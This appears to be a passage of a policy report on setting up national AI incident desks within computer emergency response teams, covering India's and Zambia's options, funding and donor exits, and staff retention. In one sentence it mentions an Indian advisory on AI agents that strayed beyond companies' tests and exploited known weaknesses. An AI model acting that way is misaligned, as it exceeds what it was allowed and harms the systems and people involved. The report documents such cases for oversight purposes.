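- find out in each case whether an AI system was involved, how many people it harmed, and whether the operator can switch it off or have staff check its decisions;
- send the other operators a short warning when the same fault could affect them;
- write to the developer when a case requires it, and record whether it answers.

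The four staff should not test or certify AI products, build a public database of every AI failure in the country, judge deepfakes and political content, or fine anyone. Certification alone could take up all their time, and it would be awkward for them to investigate a product they had approved. If someone calls about a hospital or a school, they should log the case and refer it to the body responsible.

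If the desk starts with one sector, the worst incident of the year may happen in another. An exception for life-threatening incidents would reduce this risk by letting the desk call on the rest of the CSIRT. Otherwise, the desk can wait to add a second sector until the four are answering reports from the first on time.

### India's debate over a host

India has a strong CSIRT, CERT-In, but its powers fit only some AI incidents. Under the Information Technology Act, 2000, it may demand information from service providers, data centres, companies and any other person, and may give them directions. Refusing is punishable by up to a year in prison, a fine or both. Organisations must report listed incidents within six hours, and since 2022 the list has included attacks on AI systems.

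Agarwal and Nene found that some failures of AI systems do not have to be reported under the rules that govern CERT-In, India's telecoms laws or its data protection act. Agarwal works for the Department of Telecommunications but wrote in a personal capacity. They concede that a complete network outage caused by AI would count as a cyber incident under CERT-In's rules. But they give the example of a model that steers 5G antenna signals. If its training and test data both came mostly from users along one diagonal path, the model would pass its tests and then give people elsewhere poorer service. Nobody has broken in, the network still works and no personal data has leaked, so none of the three sets of laws requires a report. The same is true of a model whose performance slowly declines, or one that sends repair crews to the wrong places after a storm.

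The definition of a cyber incident in CERT-In's rules also mentions events that undermine public confidence or harm the national economy. A lawyer might stretch this wording to cover a biased model, but that would be a poor basis for AI reporting because the same words could cover almost any embarrassing event.

Agarwal and Nene propose to close the gap in telecoms only, so their plan would not help a borrower or a hospital patient. The government would widen the definition of a reportable incident in the telecoms rules, require operators to report high-risk AI failures, and put an existing organisation in charge as the "nodal agency". They suggest either the Telecommunication Engineering Centre or the telecoms regulator, TRAI. They argue that a government department could have conflicts of interest and too little expertise, and that companies might not see a private body as neutral. Using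 an existing organisation would be quick, but the Engineering Centre is itself part of the telecoms department. The agency would also both collect frank accounts of failures and penalise operators that break the reporting rules, a combination that worried participants at the 2018 workshop. To address this, Agarwal and Nene would protect people who report in good faith from liability.

Raju and Ravindran want one independent ombudsman for all sectors, because India has no equivalent of CERT-In for AI. The ombudsman would run a national database linked to local ones, while each sector's regulator could fine companies or take an AI system out of use. The plan's best feature is that it separates reporting from punishment. The ombudsman's independence is less certain, because the board that manages incidents would sit under the IndiaAI Mission, the government's programme for promoting AI. The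 ombudsman would find it awkward to publish failures in systems that the programme had paid for.

Under the plan, the database would at first only collect incident reports from a closed group of developers, AI users and trusted organisations in a single sector. Mandatory reporting would come next, then voluntary reporting, and finally reports from citizens. Because the people harmed would be the last to report, a developer's account may be the only one on file for some time. The body would also eventually become a "controller/regulator", which would end the separation that made it attractive.

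The government has so far adopted neither plan. India still has no general AI law (Narayanan, Gupta and Sakarya, 2026, in *Cybersecurity 2026*) and relies on governance guidelines that the IT ministry published in November 2025. In January 2026 the government's Principal Scientific Adviser proposed a national AI incident database, according to *India's "Techno-Legal" AI Framework Aims to Balance Innovation and Safety* (2026), but the database does not appear to have opened. Digital Watch's *India unveils AI incident reporting guidelines for critical infrastructure* describes separate plans for reporting in telecoms, power and energy.

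On 13 April 2026 the IT ministry set up the AI Governance and Economic Group to coordinate policy between ministries (Digital Policy Alert, *Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology established AI Governance and Economic Group*). Critics objected that it left out independent regulators. *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, reports that Ravindran sits on the expert committee that advises the ministry, so the ombudsman idea has an advocate there. Meanwhile, each authority is handling AI separately. The *India AI Regulatory Tracker* (2026), from the law firm AZB & Partners, has separate chapters for the IT ministry, the competition, securities and banking regulators, and CERT-In.

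CERT-In has moved fastest, but only on security. Its October 2026 advisory covered both agents that had strayed from companies' tests and agents run by criminals. Both kinds exploited old, well-known weaknesses, as Hindustan Times' *The two kinds of AI attacker CERT-In flagged* (2026) explains, so this was familiar work for a CSIRT. In November it issued guidelines for security audits of AI systems, with four levels of risk and no exemption for small firms. The guidelines do not include their legal basis, their starting date or the penalty for ignoring them, according to Hindustan Times' *Cert-In issues AI security audit guidelines, sets 4-tier risk framework* (2026). In practice, India's CSIRT now covers AI security, but India still has no national body that takes reports from people harmed by badly made models.

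### Zambia's sector teams

Zambia published a national AI strategy in late 2024, but its relevant binding law is the *Cyber Security Act, 2025* (2025). The Act creates a Cyber Security Agency and provides for a national incident response team and further teams in individual sectors. A team for the financial sector could become the first AI reporting desk without a new institution. But because the Act is about cyber security, a faulty fraud model would probably fall outside it, as it does in India.

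The Act also keeps in place the Central Monitoring and Co-ordination Centre, through which the state intercepts communications when authorised. The response teams do not necessarily share information with the centre just because the same law covers both, but a bank or a journalist may not know that, and the warning about intelligence agencies applies here too. Before adding AI incidents to the sector teams' work, the government could forbid the teams in writing from passing reports to the centre without a court order.

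## Paying for the team after the donor leaves

Choosing a host and passing a law cost a government little, but it has to pay salaries every month to the people who answer the reports. Foreign donors almost always pay for a fixed number of years, and whether a team survives depends largely on who pays the salaries in the year after the funding ends.

### Six sources of money

A national team can live on any of six sources of money, or on a mixture of them.

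| Source | A team that has used it | Who can end it | What happens then |
|---|---|---|---|
| State budget | Tonga | The finance ministry or parliament, in any yearly budget | Tools lapse and posts stay empty, but the team often survives in a smaller form |
| Donor grant | Several Pacific teams | The donor, on the end date or earlier | Contract staff leave |
| Development-bank loan | Bangladesh | Nobody needs to, because it has a closing date | The state takes over the running costs and repays the loan |
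| Levy or licence fees | Ghana | Parliament, the courts or a public outcry | Income can stop within weeks |
| University or internet registry | PacCERT, Brazil | The host, or whoever pays the host | The team needs a new home and new salaries |
| Public-private partnership | Togo, through a joint venture | Either partner | The state has to replace staff and tools |

The state budget is the hardest of these to get into, as Vanuatu's wait for dedicated staff showed. In Tonga, where a grant covered part of the launch, APNIC's *CERTs and cyber security in the Pacific* (2017) credits the government's leadership with much of the team's early success. By March 2021 the team had become a full government department, according to APNIC's *CERT Tonga mitigates risk with awareness* (2021). Unlike a project, a department closes only if someone visibly decides to close it. A foreign training programme has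 still funded two contracted staff, according to Nepituno's *CERT Tonga and CERT NZ co-host cybersecurity training for local IT personnel*.

Grants are quicker to get but often small. In 2017 the Australian government gave APNIC's foundation 200,000 Australian dollars, or 100,000 a year for two years, to develop national teams in several Pacific countries, according to *Coordination is key to cybersecurity activities in Pacific* (APNIC, 2017).

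Levies can free a team from donors, but only if the public accepts them. In May 2024 Nigeria's central bank told banks to collect 0.5% of electronic transfers for a national cybersecurity fund run by the office that hosts the national CSIRT. The bank withdrew the order within two weeks, after a public outcry. Ghana charges far fewer people. Under a 2020 law, firms and professionals who sell security services need a licence from the Cyber Security Authority to trade legally, so they have a good reason to pay. It is unclear how much of the authority's budget the fees cover.

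An independent non-profit or the registry that hands out a country's web addresses can run a national team from outside government, according to *Getting started with a national CSIRT* (Duijnhoven, Poppink and colleagues, 2021). Brazil's team, CERT.br, belongs to such a registry, and fees for .br addresses support it. A registry in a country with a few thousand addresses would not earn enough to support a team.

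### How PacCERT ran out of money

The Pacific Islands Computer Emergency Response Team, or PacCERT, was a single team for 22 countries and territories, many of them too small to run their own. Groups in the region, including the local chapter of the Internet Society, first called for it in 2007 (Umemura 2011, *A CSIRT Covering the Pacific Island Nations*). Australia paid for a study of the idea through its contributions to ITU (Australian Government 2008). In spring 2009 Pacific officials chose the University of the South Pacific in Suva, Fiji, as the host.

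ITU then commissioned AUSCERT, a team at an Australian university, to write a business plan, which Pacific ministers endorsed in June 2010. AUSCERT gets most of its funding from members' subscriptions. Its *Computer Emergency Response Teams in 2026* (2026) lists subscription-funded teams as a separate type. The model suits a country with hundreds of companies that can afford to join, but the Pacific islands had few such companies.

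In April 2010, two months before the ministers endorsed the plan, the Pacific countries asked ITU to support PacCERT for at least five years. The Asia-Pacific Telecommunity's *Pacific Computer Emergency Response Team (PacCERT)* (2010) sets out the request and lists what each partner promised. The university offered an office, electricity, and help with personnel and accounts. Japan's aid agency, JICA, offered experts from JPCERT/CC for three years. IMPACT, a security partnership that worked with ITU, offered training scholarships and access to its resources. Four regional bodies said they would include cybersecurity in their own training and publicity. None promised to pay PacCERT's staff. The countries argued that five years would give the team time to earn enough to cover its costs, but they named no customers.

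In March 2011, nine months after endorsing the plan, the ministers were still asking ITU and other partners to consider funding the team, according to PacCERT's slides. In the slides, operations begin in November 2011, but the team's technical officer, Murgan, gave the official start as June 2012 in a talk that December (Murgan (2012), in *Pacific Computer Emergency Response Team (PacCERT)*). Murgan and a manager were the only staff. By December, people in the region had reported eight cases to them: six fraudulent emails, one defaced website and one malware infection. Japan's help was due to end that month.

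PacCERT suspended its work on 31 December 2014, about three years after it started. Both the manager and the technical officer had left "because of no funds". PacCERT still had the office and equipment its partners had promised in 2010, but nobody had promised to pay the staff.

At a meeting in Tonga in June 2015, officials from the region discussed whether to revive PacCERT. According to the minutes, ITU's *Pacific ICT Officials' Meeting* (2015), the Marshall Islands called on donors to help, and Niue and Solomon Islands supported a revival. Vanuatu's delegate pointed out that Pacific countries had given little financial support. The minutes of the discussion record no offer of money, and PacCERT never reopened.

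The fullest explanation is in PRIF's *Cybersecurity and Safeguarding Electronic Transactions in the Pacific Islands* (2019), written for a group of development agencies by consultants who visited seven Pacific countries in 2018 and 2019. It concludes that PacCERT was largely detached from the countries it served and gave them little of value locally, so they were not prepared to fund it. The consultants were looking back several years, but the eight cases support their conclusion. Still, two people could hardly have done much more for 22 countries. PacCERT was too small to win the member support it needed to grow.

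National pride may also have played a part. *Cybersecurity Maturity in the Pacific Islands* (Adams, Oliver and Rudolph) concludes that Pacific countries want teams that answer to their own governments and cooperate with one another. That conclusion is based on interviews with only four people, two of them from the Pacific, but it is consistent with Tonga, Papua New Guinea and Samoa all setting up national teams after PacCERT closed.

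Since April 2018 Australia has funded a looser arrangement, the Pacific Cyber Security Operational Network (PaCSON). Its members keep a list of contacts and share information about threats, but the network does not respond to incidents, according to Cybil Portal's *Pacific Cyber Security Operational Network (PaCSON)*. This is cheaper than a shared team, but a country without its own analysts cannot ask the network to handle an attack.

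### Teams that outlived their start-up money

World Bank financing and advice helped set up Bangladesh's government team between 2016 and 2020. The team kept working after the project ended. It trained more than 1,800 civil servants in 67 sessions in 2021 and ran a drill in 2022 (World Bank, 2025). The Bank also reports that the team resolves 70% of reported incidents within two hours, but this figure is hard to interpret because a team that receives mostly junk email and false alarms could easily reach it. The team protects the government's own systems, which gives ministers a direct reason to keep paying for it.

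Ghana had three civil servants working on cybersecurity when the World Bank's support began in 2014. A 2026 World Bank summary dates the support from 2006, probably because it includes an earlier digital government project. The Bank helped to set up the national CSIRT by 2017, and Ghana later made it part of the Cyber Security Authority, which has more than 100 staff. The support lasted until 2023, far longer than most grants. By then, the authority had its own law, its own staff and the power to charge for licences.

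Bhutan's team also lasted, and Bhutan has fewer people than Fiji. The Bank supported the team from 2015 to 2018, and between 2016 and 2023 it handled about 1,200 incidents and issued more than 600 alerts. Ghana's success alone might only show that larger countries find it easier to pay, since Ghana is much bigger than any Pacific island state.

Unlike PacCERT, each of these teams worked for a single government, which could put the team's staff on the state payroll. The Bank's later project in the Kyrgyz Republic followed the same pattern. ITU paid for hardware and software, and the Bank held 13 workshops to train civil servants, whom the state was already paying. That project is too recent to show much about whether such teams survive after donors leave.

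The Bank was describing its own projects and had little reason to publicise the ones that faded. FIRST's count is less encouraging. In 2024, FIRST found an operational team in only 15 of the 48 countries in the Bank's two African regions, which exclude North Africa and Djibouti. Dominioni and Hinkel's 2025 list of African countries with a national team must include at least 26 of the same 48. FIRST may use a stricter definition or mostly know its own members, or some of the other teams may have a name and a mandate but do little work.

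*Strengthening Cybersecurity in the Pacific Islands* (Prasad, 2024) provides more direct evidence of dependence. In June 2022, 14 Pacific governments reported 71 cybersecurity projects, only 13 of them paid for with national money. Many of the region's projects were short, including some that paid for response team staff, and Prasad found little evidence that governments were taking over the projects. The survey counted projects rather than ordinary running costs, so it might miss a team that a ministry funds in full.

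### Donors that left in 2025 and 2026

New Zealand's partnership with Pacific teams ended in June 2025 after five and a half years. It had paid for 2.5 full-time posts, according to Cybil Portal's *Cert NZ Pacific Partnership Programme*. The staff prepared training, arranged mentoring and secondments, and helped with incidents when a partner asked. By comparison, Vanuatu's whole team had three people in 2019.

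New Zealand still has some involvement in the region. An official from its National Cyber Security Centre and one from Tonga's team introduced PaCSON's *Capacity Building Action Plan*, which covers 2025 to 2028 and sets out what Pacific teams need. The plan could help donors choose sensible projects, but it provides no money for salaries.

The United States made much larger cuts. It froze most of its foreign aid in January 2025 and closed its aid agency, USAID, that July. In January 2026 it announced that it would leave dozens of international organisations, including GFCE. It had also been a partner in the World Bank's cybersecurity trust fund, which began in 2021 with Estonia, Israel, Japan, the Netherlands and the Gates Foundation. It is unclear how much these changes affected response teams. American help was often training, like the workshop in Abidjan, so the teams that relied on it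 will probably lose courses and contacts before staff positions.

Britain, which paid for the reviews of Commonwealth teams, announced in February 2025 that it would cut its aid from 0.5% to 0.3% of national income by 2027. Cybersecurity may escape some of the cuts, because donors also fund it for their own security. Australia, for example, increased its cybersecurity programme in the Pacific and neighbouring regions from 4 million to 38 million Australian dollars between 2016 and 2019. Teams cannot count on this, however, and donors may not pay in full the grants they agreed to before 2025.

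### A budget for eight people

Suppose a national CSIRT has eight staff, enough to run a full service during office hours by Grobler and Bryk's rule of thumb. The US dollar figures below are illustrative assumptions.

| Cost | Assumption | Dollars a year |
|---|---|---|
| Salaries | 8 people at $18,000, including taxes and pensions | 144,000 |
| Training | $2,000 a person | 16,000 |
| Tools | Equipment, licences and repairs | 30,000 |
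| Travel and memberships | Association fees, drills and meetings | 20,000 |
| Total | | 210,000 |

The host provides the office for free. The training budget is larger than most of the 16 surveyed teams had, while the tools budget is within the usual range. Salaries affect the total most. At $30,000 a person, it would rise to $306,000. Exchange rates also matter, because the team will probably pay for tools and travel in dollars. If the local currency loses a third of its value, the $50,000 for tools and travel will cost 50% more in local money.

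A planner can replace these assumptions with local pay scales and the advice on costs and staffing in *Digital First Responders* (de Salins and Collett, 2024), published jointly by the World Bank and FIRST. The Organization of American States' *Practical Guide for CSIRTs* (2023) also has an annex on drawing up a budget.

Suppose a donor offers $630,000, enough to cover the team's costs for three years. The donor can pay the full cost for three years and then stop, or it can pay the full cost in the first year, reduce its payment by a fifth of that amount each year, and stop after five years.

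| Year | Grant that stops: donor | Grant that stops: state | Grant that tapers: donor | Grant that tapers: state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 210,000 | 0 | 210,000 | 0 |
| 2 | 210,000 | 0 | 168,000 | 42,000 (20%) |
| 3 | 210,000 | 0 | 126,000 | 84,000 (40%) |
| 4 | 0 | 210,000 (100%) | 84,000 | 126,000 (60%) |
| 5 | 0 | 210,000 (100%) | 42,000 | 168,000 (80%) |
| 6 | 0 | 210,000 (100%) | 0 | 210,000 (100%) |
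| Total | 630,000 | 630,000 | 630,000 | 630,000 |

Over six years, the donor and the state each pay the same total whether the grant stops after year three or tapers off. If it stops, the finance ministry has to find $210,000 in year four for a team it has never paid for, whereas a taper raises the ministry's costs by at most $42,000 a year.

The taper also gives an earlier warning that the state may not pay. If the state fails to pay its share in year two, the team is $42,000 short, but it can keep all eight people by cancelling new tools and some travel. The donor has spent only a third of the grant and can insist on an answer before paying more. When a grant stops after three years without a taper, the government's unwillingness to pay may become clear only once the donor has no money left to withhold.

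It would be sensible for the state to take over salaries first, because PacCERT kept its equipment but lost its staff. In this budget, the state could add two people to its payroll each year from year two, at $36,000, and put the other $6,000 towards running costs. By year five it would employ all eight staff, and the donor would be paying only for tools, travel and training. If the donor left early, the team would have old equipment but would still have the staff to respond to incidents.

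Some finance ministers will prefer a grant that ends all at once, since they pay nothing for three years and may not be in office in the fourth. Many donors also cannot commit to five years of funding. A donor limited to three could pay $210,000, then $140,000, then $70,000. The state's share would rise by $70,000 a year, and the donor would save $210,000. These increases are larger than under a five-year plan, but still far smaller than a jump from nothing to the full cost.

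### What this predicts for AI incident work

An AI incident desk would probably start as an addition to an existing team. Four more people on the same pay and training would cost $80,000 a year, which would raise the budget of the CSIRT in the example by 38%. If a three-year AI grant pays for them and then stops, the team will have to find that money on top of its ordinary costs. It may keep the AI staff by cutting computer security work, or lose them and keep a reporting form with nobody to read the submissions.

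The clearest current offer of money comes from the World Bank. In 2026 it announced plans to treat cybersecurity, data protection and AI governance as one area, and to write security and data protection requirements into its digital financing agreements with countries. AI plans would become part of its "Country Compacts for Digital and AI". This favours countries that put AI incidents inside an existing CSIRT or data protection authority. The Bank says that joining up these areas produces stronger institutions, but it gives no comparison to support this.

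Most of this money would be loans. Between 2013 and 2023 the World Bank provided $250 million in financing and $20 million in grants for cybersecurity in 64 countries, an average of about $4.2 million per country over ten years. That average is twice the eight-person team's budget, but it also covered strategies, laws and assessments, and some countries received far more than others. The World Bank's *Building cyber resilience at national scale* describes a $40 million programme for the Philippines' broadband and telecoms networks, but that programme is for network operators and does not address people harmed by AI.

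How long the money lasts depends on the project. The Bank supported Bangladesh's team for about four years and Ghana's cybersecurity work for nine or more. The current round of its fund for the poorest countries, the International Development Association, runs until June 2028, and donors will then decide how much to put into the next one. A government that starts an AI desk in 2027 should assume the terms will change while the desk is still new.

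A finance ministry could agree with the Bank to make permanent posts for the AI desk a condition of general budget support. The Bank sometimes requires a country to pass a law before it releases this support, as it did with Cameroon's 2024 law on civil registration. The condition on posts would bind later ministers only until the Bank had paid the last instalment, so the government would need to put the posts in the budget before then.

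AI developers may also offer to pay. A desk that depended on a developer's money would eventually have to investigate its own funder, so a government would do better to accept such money only for shared training, not for salaries.

The record of the existing teams suggests some signs, visible early on, that a grant will leave nothing behind:

- The state pays no salaries in the second year, and nobody at the finance ministry can name the budget line that will take over.
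- The staff are on project contracts at pay that the civil service cannot match, so they will leave when the project does.
- The plan relies on future fees, but no company has agreed in writing to pay them. PacCERT's planners made this mistake.
- The donor or its consultants chose the software. Officials in the Pacific told PRIF's consultants that this was common and that the product was sometimes simply one the consultants knew. The state may then inherit a yearly licence that it would not have bought.
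- Few people use the service. PacCERT had received eight cases by December 2012, two years before it closed. An AI desk should count its reports, and the different organisations sending them, from its first month.

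## Hiring, training and keeping staff

Putting a response team on the government's permanent payroll doesn't guarantee that its staff will stay. Nearly all the teams in the survey were short of qualified staff, and every course a team pays for makes its analysts more attractive to employers that can pay them more.

### Why trained analysts leave

BusinessWorld reported in 2025 that government agencies in the Philippines pay cybersecurity staff about 50,000 pesos a month, while private companies pay 200,000. The higher figure probably applies to experienced people, because a practitioner in a 2024 Rappler article put normal pay in the field at 40,000 to 90,000 pesos. A beginner may gain little by leaving the government, but an analyst with five years' experience may gain a great deal.

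Ghana shows the same pattern. GhanaWeb (2025) reports that young experts there spend four or five years in the public sector and then leave for private firms that pay four to ten times as much, or for employers in Britain, the United States and Canada. In Sri Lanka, Thilina Panduka, who chairs the association of government IT professionals, told Munasinghe (2026) that private salaries were 300% to 1,000% higher than government ones (four to eleven times as high) and that the gap widens with experience. The association wants higher pay for its members, so it has a reason to choose striking examples, but the range is close to Ghana's.

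Matching local private pay would not stop emigration. A 25-year-old developer at IBM's Philippine office told BusinessWorld that pay in Manila was too low and that he was looking for work overseas. A former Philippine technology minister estimated that eight in ten of the country's cybersecurity experts work abroad.

Staff also leave because they cannot get promoted. Panduka said that a member of Sri Lanka's government IT service needs 17 years to reach a director's post, while someone in the administrative service needs six or seven. Most ministries have no IT post at that level, and almost all the senior IT jobs are in Colombo, so staff who want to live near their families elsewhere eventually resign. Uganda has also lost senior staff. Kampala Post's *Massive Staff Exodus Rocks NITA-U as Two Top Bosses Resign* (2020) describes two senior resignations within two months at the authority that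 houses the national team. One, a director with ten years' service, went to the University of Oxford. The headline overstates the losses, but replacing a director takes much longer than replacing a junior analyst.

Evidence from Sri Lanka's national team is mixed on the expectation that short contracts make all this worse. The National Audit Office of Sri Lanka's *Sri Lanka CERT (Private) Limited*, an audit for 2024, says the team has hired everyone on contract since it was founded. The team had 23 staff at the end of 2020 (Sri Lanka CERT, 2023) and 27 a year later. Sri Lanka CERT's *Annual Report 2021* (2023) says it recruited seven people in between, so about three must have left, or 12% of the staff. The report credits "low staff attrition" for a successful year. The pandemic made moving abroad difficult in 2021, so attrition may have risen since.

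### Why empty posts stay empty

*Government sanctions new posts to hire cyber security professionals* (Singh, 2017) reports that India's team, CERT-In, had about 20 regular staff and a similar number on contract in May 2017. Recruitment had been pending for at least five years when the government approved 111 new posts. CERT-In was still short of staff in March 2026. The IT ministry told the Indian parliament's Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology that CERT-In was "in urgent need of additional manpower". The government had approved 192 technical posts and 22 others, but CERT-In had yet to fill them. Its budget had grown every year since 2022, so money was probably not the main obstacle.

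Candidates for Sri Lanka's government IT service sit an exam and then wait about two years for an appointment, by which time many of the best have found other work. In South Africa, the department that hosts the national team had 18% of its posts vacant in July 2024, twice its target, according to ITWeb.

### How many trained people ten posts provide

A simple model shows what these delays cost. Suppose a team has N posts and a fraction a of its staff leaves each year. Each departure leaves a post empty for v months, and the replacement then needs t months of training to do the full job. The team loses aN(v + t) months of fully trained work a year, and dividing by 12 gives the average number of posts that are not fully filled:

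aN(v + t)/12

If a team has ten posts and a leaving rate of 30%, three people leave each year. Each replacement takes six months to hire and twelve to train, so the team loses 18 months of trained work per departure. Three departures add up to 54 months, or 4.5 posts, which leaves the team with the work of five or six trained people.

| Change | Leaving rate | Months vacant | Months of training | Posts not fully filled |
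|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 6 | 12 | 4.5 |
| Hire twice as fast | 30% | 3 | 12 | 3.75 |
| Halve training time | 30% | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Halve the leaving rate | 15% | 6 | 12 | 2.25 |

Halving the leaving rate helps most because each person who stays avoids both a vacancy and a year of training. The 30% rate is a bad case. If analysts stay four or five years, as in Ghana, 20% to 25% leave each year and the result is 3 to 3.75 posts. At Sri Lanka CERT's 12% rate, it would be 1.8.

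The model overstates the loss because trainees do some useful work, but it does not count the case time that senior staff lose while they teach. It also makes no distinction between staff, although no recruit can rebuild a ten-year veteran's contacts in twelve months. Nor does it account for the way departures tend to cluster, because the people who remain take on more work and may start looking for jobs themselves.

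The formula also overestimates the shortage when vacancies are very long, because it counts resignations from empty posts. With a two-year wait like Sri Lanka's, it gives nine posts out of ten without a trained person. Following one post over time gives a better estimate. At a leaving rate of 30% a year, an analyst stays 40 months on average, and the post is then empty for 24. The post lacks a trained person for 36 of those 64 months, or 56% of the time, which makes 5.6 posts out of ten. The same correction lowers the original estimate from 4.5 to 3.9.

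### Pay, contracts and bonds

The most direct remedy is to pay staff outside the civil service scale. Sri Lanka CERT is a state-owned company whose pay follows that of the state IT agency that founded it. Its job advertisement *Security Operation Centre (SOC) Manager*, with a June 2026 deadline, offers a salary based on "current industry standards". Togo's team is run by a joint venture and has similar freedom to set pay. Both cases suggest that the approach is workable, but neither team has published figures showing that it keeps staff longer than a ministry would.

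A team's freedom to set its own pay can be fragile. The National Audit Office of Sri Lanka found in its audit for 2019 that the team had no approved staffing plan or recruitment scheme. Managers replied that both had existed since 2020, but the office found them still unapproved in 2023 and 2024. The auditors also objected to pay rises worth 6.3 million rupees for 19 employees, because no approved scheme covered the rises. A team with its own pay scale should get the finance ministry to approve the scheme in writing at the start, because a later audit could otherwise call into question the salaries that keep its best people.

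Governments may be unable to raise pay for all staff. Panduka recalled that an earlier proposal to match private salaries for Sri Lanka's government IT staff failed because the government did not want to disturb its pay structure. In February 2026, Sri Lanka was still recruiting a separate group of software developers at market rates through a body called GovTech. Allan Cabanlong, GFCE's regional director for Southeast Asia, has proposed performance-based pay for Philippine cybersecurity staff instead of blanket increases.

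A small team could limit the cost by paying market rates only for its senior posts. In the eight-person budget above, raising the pay of two senior analysts from $18,000 to $36,000 each would add $36,000 a year, or 17% of the total. The other six staff might resent the difference, but they would also have a well-paid job to work towards without leaving the team.

In 2015–16 a contractor ran the operations of South Africa's national team, the Cybersecurity Hub, on a budget of 11.8 million rand, according to a parliamentary answer on the People's Assembly website. Most of the contractor's staff on the project had master's degrees. A contractor can pay market salaries, but the state loses the experience of the contractor's staff when the contract ends, unless its own people have worked beside them.

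A service bond is an agreement that an employee will stay for a set time after training or repay the cost. No published study appears to have tested bonds on national response teams, but they seem unlikely to keep staff after ordinary courses. If a team spends $2,000 on an analyst's training, a private employer in the Philippines offering 150,000 pesos more a month could cover the repayment for less than one month of the extra pay. A bond might work better after a master's degree abroad, which costs far more. Bonds could also put off good applicants who do not want to commit themselves.

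### Spreading skills through the team

Since some people will leave anyway, a team should make sure that more than one person can do each job. Most of the national teams that Bills and colleagues worked with wanted every analyst to know basic tasks, whatever their speciality, so that anyone could help in a crisis. Small teams did better with some cross-training. Many also used job shadowing, in which a junior sits beside a senior colleague, or two specialists learn each other's work. Both methods take only staff time, but the evidence for them comes from the teams' own accounts.

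Some teams had hired only beginners, and the manager was the only senior analyst. The manager then spent much of the time meeting ministers and the organisations the team served, and other work went undone. Bills and colleagues recommend hiring analysts at several levels of experience and giving outside relations to somebody else. An AI desk will need a separate person for outside relations even more than a CSIRT does, because it has to deal with regulators, operators, developers and the press. On a desk of four, one person should handle these contacts and need not be a technical expert.

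Universities can shorten hiring and training. Since 2011, Turkey's national team has worked with private companies and universities to run summer camps for students. Some of the camps had a second track on strategy and conflict for social science students. The team's experts also taught on new graduate courses at two universities, and taught less as the universities found their own teachers. Egypt's team helped a government technology institute design a cybersecurity course, taught on it and supervised students' projects. Hountomey and colleagues report that this and similar partnerships gave the team and other Egyptian employers a steady supply of recruits, but give no numbers. Tunisia's team compared what local courses taught with what employers needed and proposed changes.

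In the model, these schemes reduce v and t but don't change a. A graduate who has already spent a summer with the team may need six months of training instead of twelve, but will still receive better offers a few years later. Camps and courses also take up the time of senior analysts, who are usually the scarcest people on the team.

Travelling advisers are a way to borrow senior people. Britain has paid for a small number of specialists, such as people who had built incident response at home, to visit other countries' teams. A typical visit lasted three days and covered management and technical questions. APNIC's specialist trained new teams across its region and visited internet providers. GFCE describes the advisers as having connected entire communities, although that is the judgement of the organisations that ran the schemes. Three days are enough to review a difficult case or a draft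 procedure, but an adviser cannot replace an analyst who has resigned. The benefit comes from repeated visits by the same adviser, who remembers the country's earlier problems.

A visiting adviser shared by several countries suits AI incident response well, because few people anywhere have investigated an AI incident. An adviser who visited eight countries three times a year, for three days each time, would spend 72 days a year on site and could help by video call between visits. A donor could pay for one such post more easily than for a senior AI specialist in each country.

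### Procedures that outlast the staff

Some national teams have lost much of their staff during revolutions or constitutional changes. Bills and colleagues, who do not name the countries, report that the teams' work shrank and that some nearly dissolved. Written procedures helped them survive. The teams quickly moved the remaining staff into vacant senior posts, where they followed the procedures to keep the most important functions going. The teams then trained junior staff and new recruits until they could offer the full service again. Where the upheaval had also changed which organisations a team served, the team revised its procedures and services accordingly.

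The argument that good manuals help a team survive staff departures is convincing, because a newly promoted analyst can follow a manual when the colleague they would have asked has left the country. However, teams that dissolved are less likely to have told their story, and some of them may have had good manuals too. Teams disciplined enough to write things down may also have had better managers.

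A new team should first write down its steps for receiving, ranking and closing a report, along with its list of contacts. Bills and colleagues warn that a relationship with a foreign team can collapse when the one person who maintained it resigns. They advise staff to put new contacts in a shared record and introduce a second colleague to them. Hountomey and colleagues found teams that used internal wikis for the same purpose. A manager can test the documents by asking the newest member to handle a mock report without help from the senior analysts, then revising the documents wherever the newcomer got stuck.

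### The skills an AI incident analyst needs

An AI desk needs some skills that a CSIRT already has and several that it usually lacks.

| Skill | Example | Who else hires for it |
|---|---|---|
| Interviewing | Finding out from a trader with a basic phone when the account froze | Newspapers, the police, customer service |
| Data analysis | Comparing how often a fraud model froze accounts in each district | Banks, telephone companies |
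| Testing AI systems | Sending a lending model the same application with one detail changed | AI developers, consultancies, banks |
| Computer security | Checking whether an intruder or an AI agent altered the records | Security companies, foreign employers |
| Law | Working out which records an operator must hand over | Law firms, regulators |

Competition for incident response staff is likely to grow. A survey by South Africa's CSIR, a state research council, found that organisations there ranked incident response among their top security skills and expected to need AI and privacy skills next. India has offered a certificate in AI security since September 2024, according to the Press Information Bureau (2025). The course teaches people to protect AI systems, which would help more with a break-in than with an unfair lending model. It also gives analysts a qualification they could use to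 move to a bank.

No single recruit will have all five skills, so a desk should bring together people with different skills. It could look for someone who has handled complaints at a mobile-money company, or a statistician from the census office, whom security firms are less likely to poach. Some CSIRTs have already recruited people from outside cybersecurity and trained them through mentoring and exercises.

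At the same rates, a four-person desk would lose 1.2 people a year, and on average 1.8 of its posts would not be fully filled. It would usually have about two trained analysts, and sometimes one.

### Whether AI agents ease the shortage

AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, can now do much of an analyst's routine work. They can sort incoming reports, spot duplicates, ask for missing details and suggest which case to handle first. They can write and run code that searches millions of log entries and builds a timeline of an attack. They can also translate a complaint for a developer abroad and draft the reply in the victim's language.

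Some teams have plenty of such work. Sri Lanka CERT (2024) received 20,033 reports about social networks in 2023, including fake accounts, threats and harassment, and 409 about cybersecurity. That is about 80 social network reports every working day. If each takes a person 15 minutes, they take about 5,000 hours a year, or nearly three full-time jobs. If staff instead spent five minutes checking an agent's work on each report, they would need about one full-time person, saving almost two. That would be a real help to a team of 27, which Panduka said in February 2026 was overwhelmed with requests from government bodies whose sites had come under attack.

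Agents could also shorten training. A newcomer can ask one to explain an unfamiliar log or find the right procedure, without interrupting a senior colleague. Cutting t from twelve months to six would have the same effect as in the table above, and would lower the four-person desk's 1.8 to 1.2. Agents could also help by translating training materials, which GFCE found often exist only in English or the language of the project. Small teams that rely on open-source software could use agents to adapt and maintain it. An agent can also sort reports at night, when few small teams can afford staff.

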